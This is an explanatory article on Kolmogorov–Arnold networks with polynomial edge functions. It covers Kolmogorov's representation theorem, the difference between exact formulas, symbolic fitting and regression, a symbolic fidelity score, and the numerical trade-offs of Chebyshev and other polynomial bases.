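# Reading symbolic formulas from neural networks with polynomial edge functions

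## Networks with functions on their connections

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small computations that pass numbers to one another. The points where numbers arrive are called nodes, and the connections between them are called edges. Nodes are arranged in layers. The first layer holds the inputs, the last holds the output, and any layers in between are called hidden layers. Training fits the function to data. A computer repeatedly runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the error, and slightly changes the network's adjustable numbers, called parameters, to reduce it.

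In a standard multilayer perceptron (MLP), each edge carries a numerical weight and each node applies a fixed nonlinear function. In *KAN*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed the Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN), in which each edge carries a learnable function of one variable, called the edge function, and the nodes only add. Because an edge function has only one variable, anyone can plot it as a curve and sometimes recognise it as a square or a sine. If every edge function has a formula, so does the whole network, because the rest is addition.

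### One node of each kind

Take a node with two inputs, $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$. In an MLP its edges might carry the weights 1.5 and −0.5, and the node might add a constant (a bias) of 0.5. The node first forms the weighted sum:

$$1.5 \cdot 2 - 0.5 \cdot 3 + 0.5 = 2$$

It then applies its fixed function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero, so the output here is 2. If $x_2$ were 9, the sum would be −1 and the output 0. Training can change the three numbers 1.5, −0.5 and 0.5, but not the shape of ReLU.

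In a KAN the same two edges might carry the functions $\varphi_1(t) = t^2 + 1$ and $\varphi_2(t) = 4t - t^2$. The node adds their values:

$$\varphi_1(2) + \varphi_2(3) = 5 + 3 = 8$$

No further function is applied to the sum. Training changes the coefficients in both functions, which changes the shapes of their curves. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, a review by Noorizadegan, Wang and colleagues (2026), explains that an MLP mixes its inputs and then applies the nonlinearity, while a KAN applies nonlinearities first and then mixes the results.

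The KAN node above computes $x_1^2 + 1 + 4x_2 - x_2^2$. The formula contains no product of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and no single KAN node can produce one, since each edge receives only one input. Products need a second layer. In the conference version of the original paper, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *KAN*, report that a KAN fitted to the product $xy$ computes it through an identity from school algebra:

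$$2xy = (x+y)^2 - (x^2 + y^2)$$

One hidden node adds $x$ and $y$, and a second adds $x^2$ and $y^2$. For $x = 2$ and $y = 3$, the nodes hold 5 and 13. The edge out of the first node squares its value and halves the result, giving 12.5, and the edge out of the second multiplies its value by −½, giving −6.5. The output node adds these and gets 6.

### Layers, width and depth

A KAN layer consists of all the edge functions between one row of nodes and the next. If $x_{l,i}$ is the value at node $i$ in row $l$, then node $j$ in the next row has the value

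$$x_{l+1,j} = \sum_{i=1}^{n_l} \varphi_{l,j,i}(x_{l,i})$$

where $n_l$ is the number of nodes in row $l$ and $\varphi_{l,j,i}$ is the edge function from node $i$ to node $j$. The width of a row is its number of nodes. The depth of the network is its number of layers of edge functions. Liu and colleagues write the shape of a network as a list of widths, so the multiplying network above has shape [2, 2, 1], depth 2 and six edge functions. A network of shape [4, 9, 1] has 4·9 + 9·1 = 45.

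All six edge functions in the multiplying network are polynomials. A polynomial in one variable, such as $4t - t^2$, is a sum of whole-number powers of that variable, each multiplied by a coefficient. Its degree is the highest power present. The original KAN instead uses splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces that meet at fixed points.

An MLP of depth $L$ with $N$ nodes in each row needs on the order of $N^2L$ parameters. Liu and colleagues calculate that a KAN of the same size needs on the order of $N^2L(G+k)$, where $G$ is the number of intervals in each spline and $k$ is the degree of its pieces. With five intervals and cubic pieces, a KAN has about eight parameters per edge, where an MLP has one. They argue that KANs usually compensate by needing far fewer nodes.

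KANs and MLPs can compute largely the same functions. Noorizadegan and colleagues cite a theorem that any KAN with pure spline edges can be written exactly as an MLP whose node function is a power of ReLU. The MLP may be much larger. For a KAN of width 5 with the splines just described, the theorem gives an MLP of width 300 and up to twice the depth. A KAN is therefore useful to someone looking for a formula mainly because it has fewer nodes and puts each nonlinearity on its own edge, where a person can plot it.

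### The representation theorem

The name comes from a result in pure mathematics. In 1900 David Hilbert conjectured that some continuous functions of three variables cannot be built up from continuous functions of two. Vladimir Arnold and Andrey Kolmogorov refuted him in 1957, and Kolmogorov went further. He proved that every continuous function $f$ of $n$ variables, each running from 0 to 1, has the exact form

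$$f = \Phi_1(s_1) + \Phi_2(s_2) + \dots + \Phi_{2n+1}(s_{2n+1})$$

where each $s_q$ is itself a sum, with one function for each input:

$$s_q = \varphi_{q,1}(x_1) + \varphi_{q,2}(x_2) + \dots + \varphi_{q,n}(x_n)$$

The formula applies a function of one variable to each input, adds the results, and applies another function of one variable to the sum. It does this $2n+1$ times and adds the outcomes. For two inputs, this takes ten inner functions $\varphi_{q,p}$ and five outer functions $\Phi_q$. The formula describes a KAN of depth 2 and shape $[n, 2n+1, 1]$.

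Kolmogorov's original theorem covers continuous functions on closed, bounded sets. The version for discontinuous functions is a later result with its own proof. Papers on KANs often reduce the theorem to the slogan that addition is the only true function of several variables. Ismailov (2024), in *Addressing common misinterpretations of KART and UAT in neural network literature*, objects that this slogan claims more than Kolmogorov proved.

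The shape of the inner functions matters more for reading a network. *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant* (Kurkova, 1991) sketches the construction. Each of the $2n+1$ inner sums divides the input cube into small boxes with narrow gaps between them and maps each box to its own interval on the number line. The outer function then gives each interval the value that $f$ takes in that box. Any input point falls into a gap in at most $n$ of the $2n+1$ divisions, so it lies in a box in most of them. Repeating this with ever smaller boxes makes the representation exact, but the resulting inner function is a fractal, a staircase whose steps contain smaller staircases without end.

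The inner functions in Kolmogorov's own proof have no slope at any point, as Noorizadegan and colleagues explain. Later mathematicians found versions with limited steepness, but Anatoli Vitushkin and Gennadi Henkin proved that no set of inner functions that works for every $f$ can have continuously varying slopes. Because the inner functions are the same for every $f$, studying them reveals nothing about any particular $f$. They act as an address system, while the outer functions contain everything specific to $f$. Although a formula exists for every $f$, it is generally of no use to a reader.

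### The objection of 1989 and the replies

In 1987, Robert Hecht-Nielsen suggested that the theorem could support the use of multilayer networks. Girosi and Poggio, at MIT, disagreed. They called the theorem irrelevant in the subtitle of *Representation Properties of Networks* (Girosi and Poggio, 1989) and explained why in a longer memo, *A Theory of Networks for Approximation and Learning* (Poggio and Girosi, 1989).

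One reason is that Kolmogorov's inner functions are extremely rough, while a network needs smooth functions to give sensible answers on inputs outside its training data and to keep small input errors from causing large output errors. A computer with limited precision would also reproduce the inner functions badly, since rougher functions take more digits to store. A cleverer construction cannot always remove the difficulty. Vitushkin showed in 1954 that some functions of two variables that have continuous slopes cannot be composed exactly from addition and one-variable functions with continuous slopes.

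The other reason is that training requires functions of a fixed form with adjustable parameters. Kolmogorov's outer functions have no such form because they change with $f$, and storing them takes at least as much information as storing $f$ itself. Poggio and Girosi concluded that an exact and usable representation "seems hopeless", but they left open the possibility of an approximate one.

Kurkova pursued that possibility two years later. If the network only has to approximate $f$ to within a chosen tolerance, the construction can stop after finitely many steps, and smooth functions with ordinary parameters can approximate the resulting staircase functions. This answers both complaints for approximation, but it does little to make the network readable, since the smoothed functions still encode the input's location.

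The reply of Liu and colleagues in 2024 was of another kind. They gave up the two-layer form and allowed any width and depth, and they argued that most functions in science and daily life are smooth and have a sparse structure, in which simple steps with few inputs follow one another. Physicists, in their comparison, care more about typical cases than worst cases. Their example is

$$f = e^{\sin u + \sin v}, \qquad \text{where } u = x_1^2 + x_2^2 \text{ and } v = x_3^2 + x_4^2$$

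A KAN of shape [4, 2, 1, 1] can represent this function with smooth edge functions, using squares in the first layer, sines in the second, and an exponential in the third. A two-layer KAN may not be able to represent it smoothly.

Liu and colleagues tested this in the conference version with a rescaled variant of the function. They used 3,000 random points to train the three-layer network and a two-layer network of shape [4, 9, 1], which has the $2n+1$ hidden nodes of the theorem. They refined the splines in stages from 3 intervals to 50. The three-layer network learned smooth curves and reached lower errors. The two-layer network learned wildly oscillating functions on some edges, and with fine splines it began to overfit, matching its training points better than new ones.

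The test shows that depth can determine whether a curve is readable, but it covers only one function, and Liu and colleagues took the successful network shape from a formula they already knew. Their general theorem similarly assumes that $f$ has a representation with sufficiently smooth edge functions. Under that assumption, splines approximate $f$ with an error that shrinks like $G^{-(k+1)}$, whatever the number of inputs. With cubic pieces ($k=3$), doubling the number of intervals $G$ divides the error bound by 16. The theorem does not establish whether a given $f$ has such a representation, and Liu and colleagues call the assumption a strong one.

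Vitushkin's result also still applies when layers are added. Samadi, Müller and Schuppert (2024), in *Smooth Kolmogorov Arnold networks enabling structural knowledge representation*, use it to argue that practical KANs with smooth edges cannot represent every smooth function exactly. So the 2024 reply succeeds to the extent that real problems have the structure it assumes, which is plausible for many laws of physics but much less obvious for something like the content of a photograph.

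### Spline edges and polynomial edges

In the original KAN, each edge function has two parts:

$$\varphi(x) = w_b \, \frac{x}{1 + e^{-x}} + w_s \sum_i c_i B_i(x)$$

The sum on the right is the spline. Each $B_i$ is a fixed bump that is nonzero only on a few neighbouring intervals. Training sets the coefficients $c_i$, so it can change the curve in one place without affecting the rest. The pieces are usually cubic, and with five intervals between −1 and 1, they meet at −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Values inside the network can move outside −1 to 1 during training, so the software stretches the intervals to cover the edge's operating range, which is the range of values that reach it.

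The part on the left is the SiLU function, a fixed curve, times an adjustable multiplier. Liu and colleagues added it to improve training. No polynomial can equal SiLU, because SiLU approaches zero for large negative $x$, while every non-constant polynomial grows without limit in magnitude in both directions.

An exact formula for such an edge is possible but unwieldy. It needs five cubics for the five-interval spline, a rule for which cubic applies where, and a term containing an exponential. Combining edges makes the formula more complicated, because two inputs with five intervals each divide the input plane into 25 rectangles, each with its own pair of cubics, and the next layer's splines divide these rectangles further. To get a short formula from a spline KAN, a person normally has to replace the learned curves with simpler functions that resemble them, so the formula describes a slightly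 different network. Liu and colleagues did this in their examples from knot theory and physics.

If an edge function is a single polynomial, say $c_0 + c_1x + c_2x^2 + c_3x^3$, the same formula applies to every input, without the pieces or the exponential. Its coefficients are the trained parameters or simple combinations of them. Sums and compositions of polynomials are polynomials, so the whole network is a polynomial in its inputs. Restricting the edges to polynomials need not limit what a KAN can approximate, provided the degree can grow.

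An exact formula may still have thousands of terms. In Quanta Magazine's *Novel Architecture Makes Neural Networks More Understandable*, Max Tegmark, one of the inventors of the KAN, described his standard for an interpretable result as "a formula you can write down on a T-shirt". In the same article, the physicist Brice Ménard cautioned that KANs are likely to work best on problems whose equations have very few variables. A network with polynomial edge functions can always be written as a polynomial, so the practical question is when a trained network can be written as a formula that a person can use.

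## What it means to read off a formula

When researchers read a formula off a network, they may rewrite the network exactly, replace each of its parts with a named function that resembles it, or fit a separate formula to its inputs and outputs. The resulting formulas can look alike, but they support different claims about what the network computes.

### Three operations on one network

Suppose that training has produced a slightly imperfect version of the network that multiplies $x$ and $y$. Its hidden nodes hold $u = x + y$ and $v = x^2 + y^2$. The edge that receives $u$ computes $0.49u^2 + 0.02u$, where a perfect network would have $0.5u^2$, and the edge that receives $v$ computes $-0.5v$. Substitution gives the exact formula

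$$0.49(x+y)^2 + 0.02(x+y) - 0.5(x^2+y^2)$$

For $x = 2$ and $y = 3$, the formula and the network both give 5.85. For $x = 20$ and $y = 30$, both give 576, although the true product is 600. Apart from rounding error, they agree on every input, including inputs unlike any in the training data. In this nested form, the formula also keeps the order of the network's steps. Someone who has it can therefore claim to know which function the network computes and how the network arrives at each value.

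In symbolic fitting, a person plots the edge curve for $u$, notices that it is nearly a parabola, and replaces it with $0.5u^2$. The whole formula then simplifies to $xy$, which gives 600 where the network gives 576. The replacement is evidence that one part of the network resembles a named function on the values that reach it, but a claim about the whole network needs a separate test because later layers can enlarge an early error. The fit to a single part can also be rough. *Exploring Hidden Semantics in Neural Networks with Symbolic Regression* (2022) describes fitting an expression to each layer of an MLP. In one comparison, three hidden nodes hold 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, while the fitted expression gives 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3.

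Symbolic regression can find a formula without examining the inside of the network. A program tries many formulas, varying their form and constants, and keeps those that best match the network's outputs. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), for example, reports a formula fitted to an MLP's predictions on 196 items, and bases no performance claim on how well the two agree. For the multiplying network, such a search might well return $xy$. That would support the claim that the outputs stay close to $xy$ on inputs like those in the sample, but not that the network works by squaring sums. *KAN 2.0* (2024), a follow-up to the original KAN paper, describes a trained network that gets the product from a different identity, $xy = ((x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2)/4$, so the formula $xy$ fits both networks without showing the steps either one uses.

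The last two operations can overlap. The software in *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) records the inputs and outputs of a single component and runs symbolic regression on them. The resulting formula describes the component only from outside, but it shows what the component does within the network. Treating components separately also makes the search easier. If the full formula consists of one unknown function inside another, and each has 1,000 candidates, a search over the whole formula must cover a million pairs, while separate searches cover only 2,000 candidates in total.

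### Every MLP is already a formula

With ReLU written as a maximum, and with a second hidden node and an output added, the MLP node from the previous section might become the complete network

$$y = 2\max(0,\ 1.5x_1 - 0.5x_2 + 0.5) - \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 4) + 0.3$$

For $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$, the hidden nodes hold 2 and 1, so $y = 3.3$. This formula is exact, and a larger MLP also has an exact formula, with more terms and more nested maxima. An exact formula therefore can't be the only requirement, since every MLP has one. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), a survey, acknowledges that neural networks already provide analytic representations and describes symbolic regression as a search for parsimonious ones.

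A useful standard therefore also needs a list of allowed functions, since otherwise someone could call the trained network $N$ and offer $y = N(x_1, x_2)$ as the answer. It needs a length limit too, since a polynomial of high enough degree can closely approximate any continuous edge curve. PySR, the symbolic regression program inside SymTorch, measures a formula's length by counting each occurrence of a variable, constant or operation. By that count $xy$ has length 3, while $0.5(x+y)^2 - 0.5(x^2+y^2)$ has length 14 if squaring counts as one operation. Longer formulas usually fit better, so PySR returns a list called a Pareto front, in which each formula is more accurate than every shorter one.

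An approximate formula also needs an error tolerance and a range of inputs. Between −1 and 1, the cubic $t - t^3/6$ differs from $\sin t$ by at most about 0.008. But at $t = 3$, the cubic is −1.5 and the sine is 0.14. Someone who replaces a cubic edge with a sine is therefore claiming only that the two approximately agree over the edge's operating range.

### Symbolic fidelity

In *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, Bagrow and Bongard (2026) turn these demands into a score for a trained KAN. Their definition, in the October 2026 revision, starts from a distribution of inputs. Running the network on these inputs determines which values reach each edge, and the score measures the edge only on those values.

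The score leaves out edges that hardly affect anything. An edge $e$ with function $\varphi_e$ counts as functionally active if its output varies enough, both relative to the node that it enters and relative to the network's output:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\varphi_e) > \eta\,\mathrm{Var}(z) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Var}(\varphi_e) > \delta\,\mathrm{Var}(f)$$

Here $z$ is the node's sum and $f$ is the network's output. Bagrow and Bongard set $\eta$ to 0.01, so an edge must have more than 1% of its node's variance to be kept. They set $\delta$ to $10^{-8}$, which removes only edges with a numerically negligible effect.

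A symbolic language starts from a finite set of basic functions, or primitives, such as $x$, $x^2$ and $\sin x$. To build an expression, we can shift and stretch any primitive $g$ into $a\,g(bx+c)+d$, and add, multiply and nest the results. The expression budget $J$ limits how many times primitives may occur in an expression; shifting and stretching don't count toward it. Thus $3\sin(2x+1) - 4$ uses one unit of the budget and $x^2 + \sin x$ uses two.

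An active edge is expressible if some expression $s$ within the budget satisfies

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{E}\big[(\varphi_e - s)^2\big]} \;\le\; \epsilon\,\mathrm{SD}(\varphi_e)$$

The left side is the typical error over the values that reach the edge, and the right side is the tolerance $\epsilon$ times the standard deviation of the edge's output. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, the expression must account for at least 99% of the edge's variance, and for $\epsilon = 0.01$ at least 99.99%. Symbolic fidelity is the fraction of active edges that are expressible.

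No program can try every expression in such a language. Bagrow and Bongard's procedure searches only sums of up to $J$ shifted and stretched primitives. It starts from a grid of frequencies and shifts, adds terms one at a time, and readjusts all the constants after each addition. Because it tries no products or nested functions, it can miss a short expression that uses them.

### A ten-edge example

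A KAN of shape [4, 2, 1] has ten edges. Take lines, squares and sines as the primitives, a budget of $J = 1$ and a tolerance of $\epsilon = 0.1$. Suppose that measurement gives the following invented values:

| Edge | Variance relative to its node | Best single primitive | Error ÷ standard deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | line | 0.03 | expressible |
| 2 | 35% | square | 0.06 | expressible |
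| 3 | 2% | sine | 0.08 | expressible |
| 4 | 0.5% | – | – | inactive |
| 5 | 60% | sine | 0.24 | not expressible |
| 6 | 35% | line | 0.02 | expressible |
| 7 | 4.5% | square | 0.15 | not expressible |
| 8 | 0.5% | – | – | inactive |
| 9 | 60% | square | 0.05 | expressible |
| 10 | 40% | sine | 0.31 | not expressible |

Edges 4 and 8 fall below the 1% threshold, leaving eight edges. Five of these are expressible, so the symbolic fidelity is 5/8, or 62.5%. If a second primitive brings edges 5 and 7 within the tolerance, the score at $J = 2$ rises to 7/8, or 87.5%. With one primitive and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the score falls to zero, because even edge 6 has an error twice the tolerance.

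Scores for real networks vary as much. Bagrow and Bongard report that the same spline KANs, which predict the strength of concrete, have a median score of 0.0% with one primitive and $\epsilon = 0.01$, and 83.2% with three primitives and $\epsilon = 0.1$. A score therefore means little without the language, budget and tolerance used to compute it.

### What the score leaves out

An edge can have a simple exact formula and still score poorly. In one benchmark, a KAN with a single edge learns $x^3 + x^2 + x$ almost perfectly between −1 and 1. With lines, squares and sines as primitives and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the median score is 0% for $J = 1$ and 100% for $J = 2$. A polynomial edge with exactly those coefficients would do no better, since the score depends only on the curve. Bagrow and Bongard also warn that the choice of language can favour networks trained with the same functions. This matters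 for their own method, because it builds named functions into the edges during training.

A high fidelity score does not guarantee an accurate network either. If no edge is active, the fidelity is 100% by convention. This happened in all ten runs of the paper's method on $2\sin x\cos y$ with no hidden layer, where the typical error was 0.99, about as large as the target's standard deviation.

The most serious limit for a reader is that the score is computed for one edge at a time. Bagrow and Bongard write that "even a fully faithful network can produce a cumbersome overall expression". Their spline KAN for concrete has 448 edges, so if every edge were active and needed three primitives, the nested formula would contain 1,344 primitives. The procedure also leaves the learned curves in place during scoring, so it never measures how far the assembled formula would differ from the network.

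### A formula for the network and a law of the world

A formula can describe a network exactly and still be wrong about the subject of the data. The formula for the imperfect multiplying network gives 576 for 20 times 30, which is exactly what the network outputs, but the correct product is 600. When nobody knows the right answer in advance, it is easy to confuse accuracy about the network with accuracy about the subject.

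Vafa, Chang and colleagues studied this with planetary orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of positions. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to predict the strength of the gravitational force and ran symbolic regression on its predictions for five samples of solar systems. Newton's law makes the force proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$ for masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ a distance $r$ apart. The search returned a different formula for each sample and never Newton's. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which contains neither the distance nor the other mass. As a control, they applied the same search to a model given the true masses, velocities and relative positions, and the search found the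 correct law every time. Since one network produced all five sets of predictions, each formula can at best summarise its outputs on one sample.

In their reply, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that what a network encodes depends on how much past data it receives. They used simplified orbits and looked for quantities that a weighted sum of the network's internal values could reproduce. A transformer that received only the last two positions encoded the force almost exactly, with an $R^2$ of about 0.999. With 100 positions, it instead encoded the shape of the elliptical orbit, and the $R^2$ for force fell to about 0.9. The network with 100 positions predicted better, so selecting for predictive accuracy alone would have favoured the one that encoded force less accurately. The method requires a person to know which quantities to look for, and it does not make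 the network produce Newton's equation.

Recovering a law from data usually requires outside assumptions. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022) reports extracting Newton's gravitational formula from a network trained on real movements in the solar system. It states that this result depended on building Newton's second and third laws and spherical symmetry into the network.

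A faithful formula can mislead more dangerously when the data come from people's decisions. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because doctors treated those patients more aggressively. A formula with a negative term for asthma would correctly describe both the model and the records. But a hospital that used the formula to decide who needs urgent care would give less treatment to patients with asthma, whose survival had depended on aggressive treatment.

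A scientific law may also be deliberately less exact than a network. Tan and colleagues point out that $F = ma$ leaves out drag and relativity, and that adding them would make it harder to understand for little gain in accuracy. In one experiment, they trained an MLP on a single path of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, and replaced it with fitted formulas. Over 200 new paths, the formulas made substantially smaller errors than the MLP. A physicist would therefore prefer the formulas, although someone auditing the MLP would count their departure from it as a defect.

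### When a faithful formula explains

Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. He distinguishes simulatability from decomposability, which requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. Symbolic fidelity is closer to decomposability because it examines the parts, while Tegmark's formula on a T-shirt is closer to simulatability.

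A model with simple parts can still be too large for a person to simulate. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) gives the example of a model with so many simple rules that nobody could work through them in their head. Lipton similarly argues that a linear model with enough inputs may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Knowing that a model is linear or polynomial is therefore not enough to tell whether a person can simulate it. Lipton concedes that what counts as a "reasonable time" for simulating a model is subjective, but thinks human limits confine the disagreement to several orders of magnitude.

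Researchers can measure how well people understand a formula. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used a survey that asked people multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and recorded how often they were right. The survey also asked how the formula behaves when one of its variables moves through an interval.

A faithful formula explains a network to someone who can calculate with it, can tell how the output responds when an input changes, and knows what the inputs stand for. Simulatability covers only the first of these abilities. Anyone with school algebra can evaluate $0.5(x+y)^2 - 0.5(x^2+y^2)$ for given numbers, but many would do so without noticing that it equals $xy$. *KAN 2.0* calls the working of its own multiplying network "far from obvious".

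Some explanations do not need a complete formula. *KAN 2.0* criticises the earlier work on KANs for treating interpretability almost entirely as extracting formulas, and argues that systems in chemistry and biology are often too complex for that. It may be enough to learn that only two inputs matter, or that they contribute separately, so that $y = g(x_1) + h(x_2)$ for some functions $g$ and $h$ that need not be identified.

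### Checking and proof without understanding

An exact formula can be useful even when nobody can take it in. A computer can work through thousands of terms and establish a fact about all of them, and a person can rely on the result without having followed each step. *Layer-wise Lipschitz-Product Control for Deep Kolmogorov–Arnold Network Representations of Compositionally Structured Functions* (2026) lists the kind of rules a program needs to do this. For example, a sine never exceeds 1 in size, and if two quantities never exceed $A$ and $B$ in size, their sum never exceeds $A + B$ and their product never exceeds $AB$.

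The imperfect multiplying network shows how this works. Multiplied out, its formula is

$$0.98xy - 0.01x^2 - 0.01y^2 + 0.02x + 0.02y$$

If $x$ and $y$ lie between −1 and 1, no term can exceed its coefficient in size. The absolute values of the coefficients add up to 1.04, so the output is never larger than that in size. After subtracting $xy$ from the formula, the same sum is 0.08, so the network's output is always within 0.08 of the true product. The error reaches 0.08 at $x = y = -1$, where the network gives 0.92 instead of 1. The bound holds over the whole square, including this corner, which a test on sample points could easily miss.

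Applying the same rules to the nested form gives a bound of 3 instead of 1.04, because $(x+y)^2$ and $x^2+y^2$ are bounded separately and their shared terms don't cancel. Both bounds are valid, but the looser one may be useless in practice. A program could also derive bounds from an MLP's formula, but polynomials have the advantage that a program can multiply them out and cancel terms exactly.

A formula used for proof, unlike one used for explanation, can be long, but its error must be known. Symbolic fidelity limits the typical error on the data, so the error on a rare input can still be large. A bound proved for the short formula $xy$ therefore guarantees nothing about the network without a bound on the largest gap between the two, which here is 0.08.

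## From polynomial edges to one formula

We can turn a network with polynomial edges into one formula by writing each edge as a polynomial in its own input, then substituting each layer into the next. The substitution takes only school algebra. Most of the difficulty comes from how software stores the edges and how the coefficients change when layers combine.

### One edge in two bases

In powers of $x$, a cubic edge function has four coefficients, $c_0$ to $c_3$. Software often stores a different set of four numbers. Sidharth SS, Gokul R and colleagues (2024), in *Chebyshev Polynomial-Based Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, built edge functions from Chebyshev polynomials, a classical sequence with one polynomial $T_k$ of each degree $k$:

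$$\varphi(x) = a_0T_0(x) + a_1T_1(x) + a_2T_2(x) + a_3T_3(x)$$

The sequence starts with $T_0 = 1$ and $T_1 = x$. Every later polynomial follows from the two before it by a recurrence:

$$T_k(x) = 2x\,T_{k-1}(x) - T_{k-2}(x)$$

This gives $T_2 = 2x \cdot x - 1 = 2x^2 - 1$ and $T_3 = 2x(2x^2 - 1) - x = 4x^3 - 3x$. For inputs between −1 and 1, every $T_k$ stays between −1 and 1, because $T_k(\cos\theta) = \cos k\theta$.

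Substituting these expressions and collecting powers of $x$ converts one set of coefficients into the other:

$$c_0 = a_0 - a_2, \qquad c_1 = a_1 - 3a_3, \qquad c_2 = 2a_2, \qquad c_3 = 4a_3$$

Suppose that training ends with $a_0 = 0.5$, $a_1 = 1.2$, $a_2 = -0.3$ and $a_3 = 0.4$. The edge is then

$$\varphi(x) = 0.8 - 0.6x^2 + 1.6x^3$$

At $x = 0.5$ both forms give 0.85. The reverse conversion uses $x^2 = (T_0 + T_2)/2$ and $x^3 = (3T_1 + T_3)/4$.

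The stored coefficient of $T_1 = x$ is 1.2, but the edge has no linear term because $T_3$ contributes a linear coefficient of $-3 \cdot 0.4 = -1.2$, which cancels it. Anyone who read the stored numbers as coefficients of powers of $x$ would wrongly report a linear effect.

### Why the basis affects training

Both bases can express exactly the same cubics. They differ in how quickly training finds the right one.

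Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes all coefficients in small steps in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Between −1 and 1, the curves of $x$ and $x^3$ look alike because both rise from −1 to 1 through zero. Raising one coefficient while lowering the other hardly changes the edge function or the error, so gradient descent is slow to find the right coefficient for each term.

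Noorizadegan and colleagues explain that, for a single edge, the squared error is a quadratic function of the coefficients. Its curvature comes from the Gram matrix, a table of the average product of every pair of basis functions over the data. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest is the matrix's condition number. A large ratio slows training because steps short enough for the steepest direction make little progress along the flattest.

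Two basis functions are orthogonal if their average product is zero. Chebyshev polynomials are orthogonal when inputs are weighted by $1/\sqrt{1-x^2}$, which makes those near −1 and 1 count for more. Legendre polynomials are orthogonal when all inputs between −1 and 1 count equally; the linear and cubic ones are $P_1 = x$ and $P_3 = (5x^3 - 3x)/2$. The table below compares the linear and cubic members of each basis for inputs spread evenly over that interval. The last column assumes a step size of one divided by the largest curvature.

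| Pair | Correlation | Condition number of Gram matrix | Steps to cut the slowest error to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$, $x^3$ | 0.92 | 27.7 | 126 |
| $T_1$, $T_3$ | −0.50 | 3.2 | 13 |
| $P_1$, $P_3$ | 0 | 2.3 | 9 |

The gap widens with the degree. *Chebyshev and The Fast Fourier Transform Methods for Signal Interpolation* (2024) reports a condition number of about 3,073 for the powers of $x$ up to $x^{10}$, while the Chebyshev basis remains well conditioned throughout. The condition number of the Gram matrix for these powers is the square of that figure, about 9.4 million.

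On real data, the size of this advantage depends on which inputs reach the edge, as Gerber and Lloyd (2026) note about their own use of the basis in *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression*. If all inputs lie between −0.1 and 0.1, for instance, $4x^3$ is tiny and $T_3$ is almost exactly $-3x$. $T_3$ is then nearly a multiple of $T_1$, and the Chebyshev pair is no better than the powers. *On the conditioning of polynomial histopolation* (2025) reports a related problem with fitting a polynomial to averages over segments instead of values at points. With poorly chosen segments, the condition number still grew exponentially with the degree, although the Chebyshev basis improved it.

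A large condition number does not always make the fit inaccurate. In *On polynomial interpolation in the monomial basis* (2022), a polynomial in powers of $x$ matched $\cos(2x+1)$ as accurately as Chebyshev interpolation did, despite a huge condition number, until its error stopped improving. But interpolation solves for all the coefficients at once, while gradient descent approaches them gradually, and the condition number affects every step. In a network with several layers, the curvature also changes during training, so the table above describes only a tendency.

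### Converting back to powers

The recurrence doubles the leading coefficient each time, so $T_k$ starts with $2^{k-1}x^k$. By degree 10 the coefficients are large and alternate in sign:

$$T_{10}(x) = 512x^{10} - 1280x^8 + 1120x^6 - 400x^4 + 50x^2 - 1$$

At $x = 1$ the terms have a combined size of 3,363 and cancel to exactly 1. If someone tidies up the formula by rounding its coefficients to two significant digits, it becomes

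$$510x^{10} - 1300x^8 + 1100x^6 - 400x^4 + 50x^2 - 1$$

which gives −41 at $x = 1$. In the Chebyshev form, by contrast, an error of 0.01 in a coefficient can never change the edge by more than 0.01 between −1 and 1.

Single-precision arithmetic, which is common in training neural networks, also rounds, keeping about seven digits. Cancellation in $T_{10}$ loses three or four of them. In $T_{20}$, the absolute values of the terms at $x = 1$ add up to about 22.6 million, and no reliable digits remain. At high degree, both the conversion and every later evaluation of the converted formula therefore need exact fractions or extra precision.

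Large coefficients can also mislead readers. If an edge contains $0.001\,T_{10}$, a ripple too small to see on a plot, the converted formula contains $0.512x^{10} - 1.28x^8 + 1.12x^6$ and further terms. These look like major effects, and a reader can't drop one without dropping the rest. This problem hardly arises for quadratic or cubic edges, and powers of $x$ are easier to read there. At degree 10, it is better to print the Chebyshev form, which is just as exact.

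### Legendre, Jacobi and other families

Chebyshev and Legendre polynomials both belong to a larger family named after Carl Jacobi. A Jacobi polynomial has two settings, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which determine the weight $(1-x)^\alpha(1+x)^\beta$ under which the family is orthogonal. Setting both to 0 gives Legendre polynomials, and setting both to −½ gives Chebyshev polynomials, up to constant factors. In the Legendre basis the cubic edge from above is

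$$0.6 + 0.96P_1 - 0.4P_2 + 0.64P_3$$

In *fKAN*, Afzal Aghaei (2024) compares the families by purpose. Chebyshev polynomials have the strongest theory behind their accuracy, Legendre polynomials have a simple orthogonality property that speeds up some calculations, and Laguerre and Hermite polynomials can handle inputs outside a bounded interval. His own network makes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ trainable, which keeps the edges polynomial. It also replaces the input $x$ with $2x^\gamma - 1$, where the exponent $\gamma$ is trainable, and this usually makes the edges non-polynomial. For example, if training gives $\gamma = 0.5$, the edges contain square roots.

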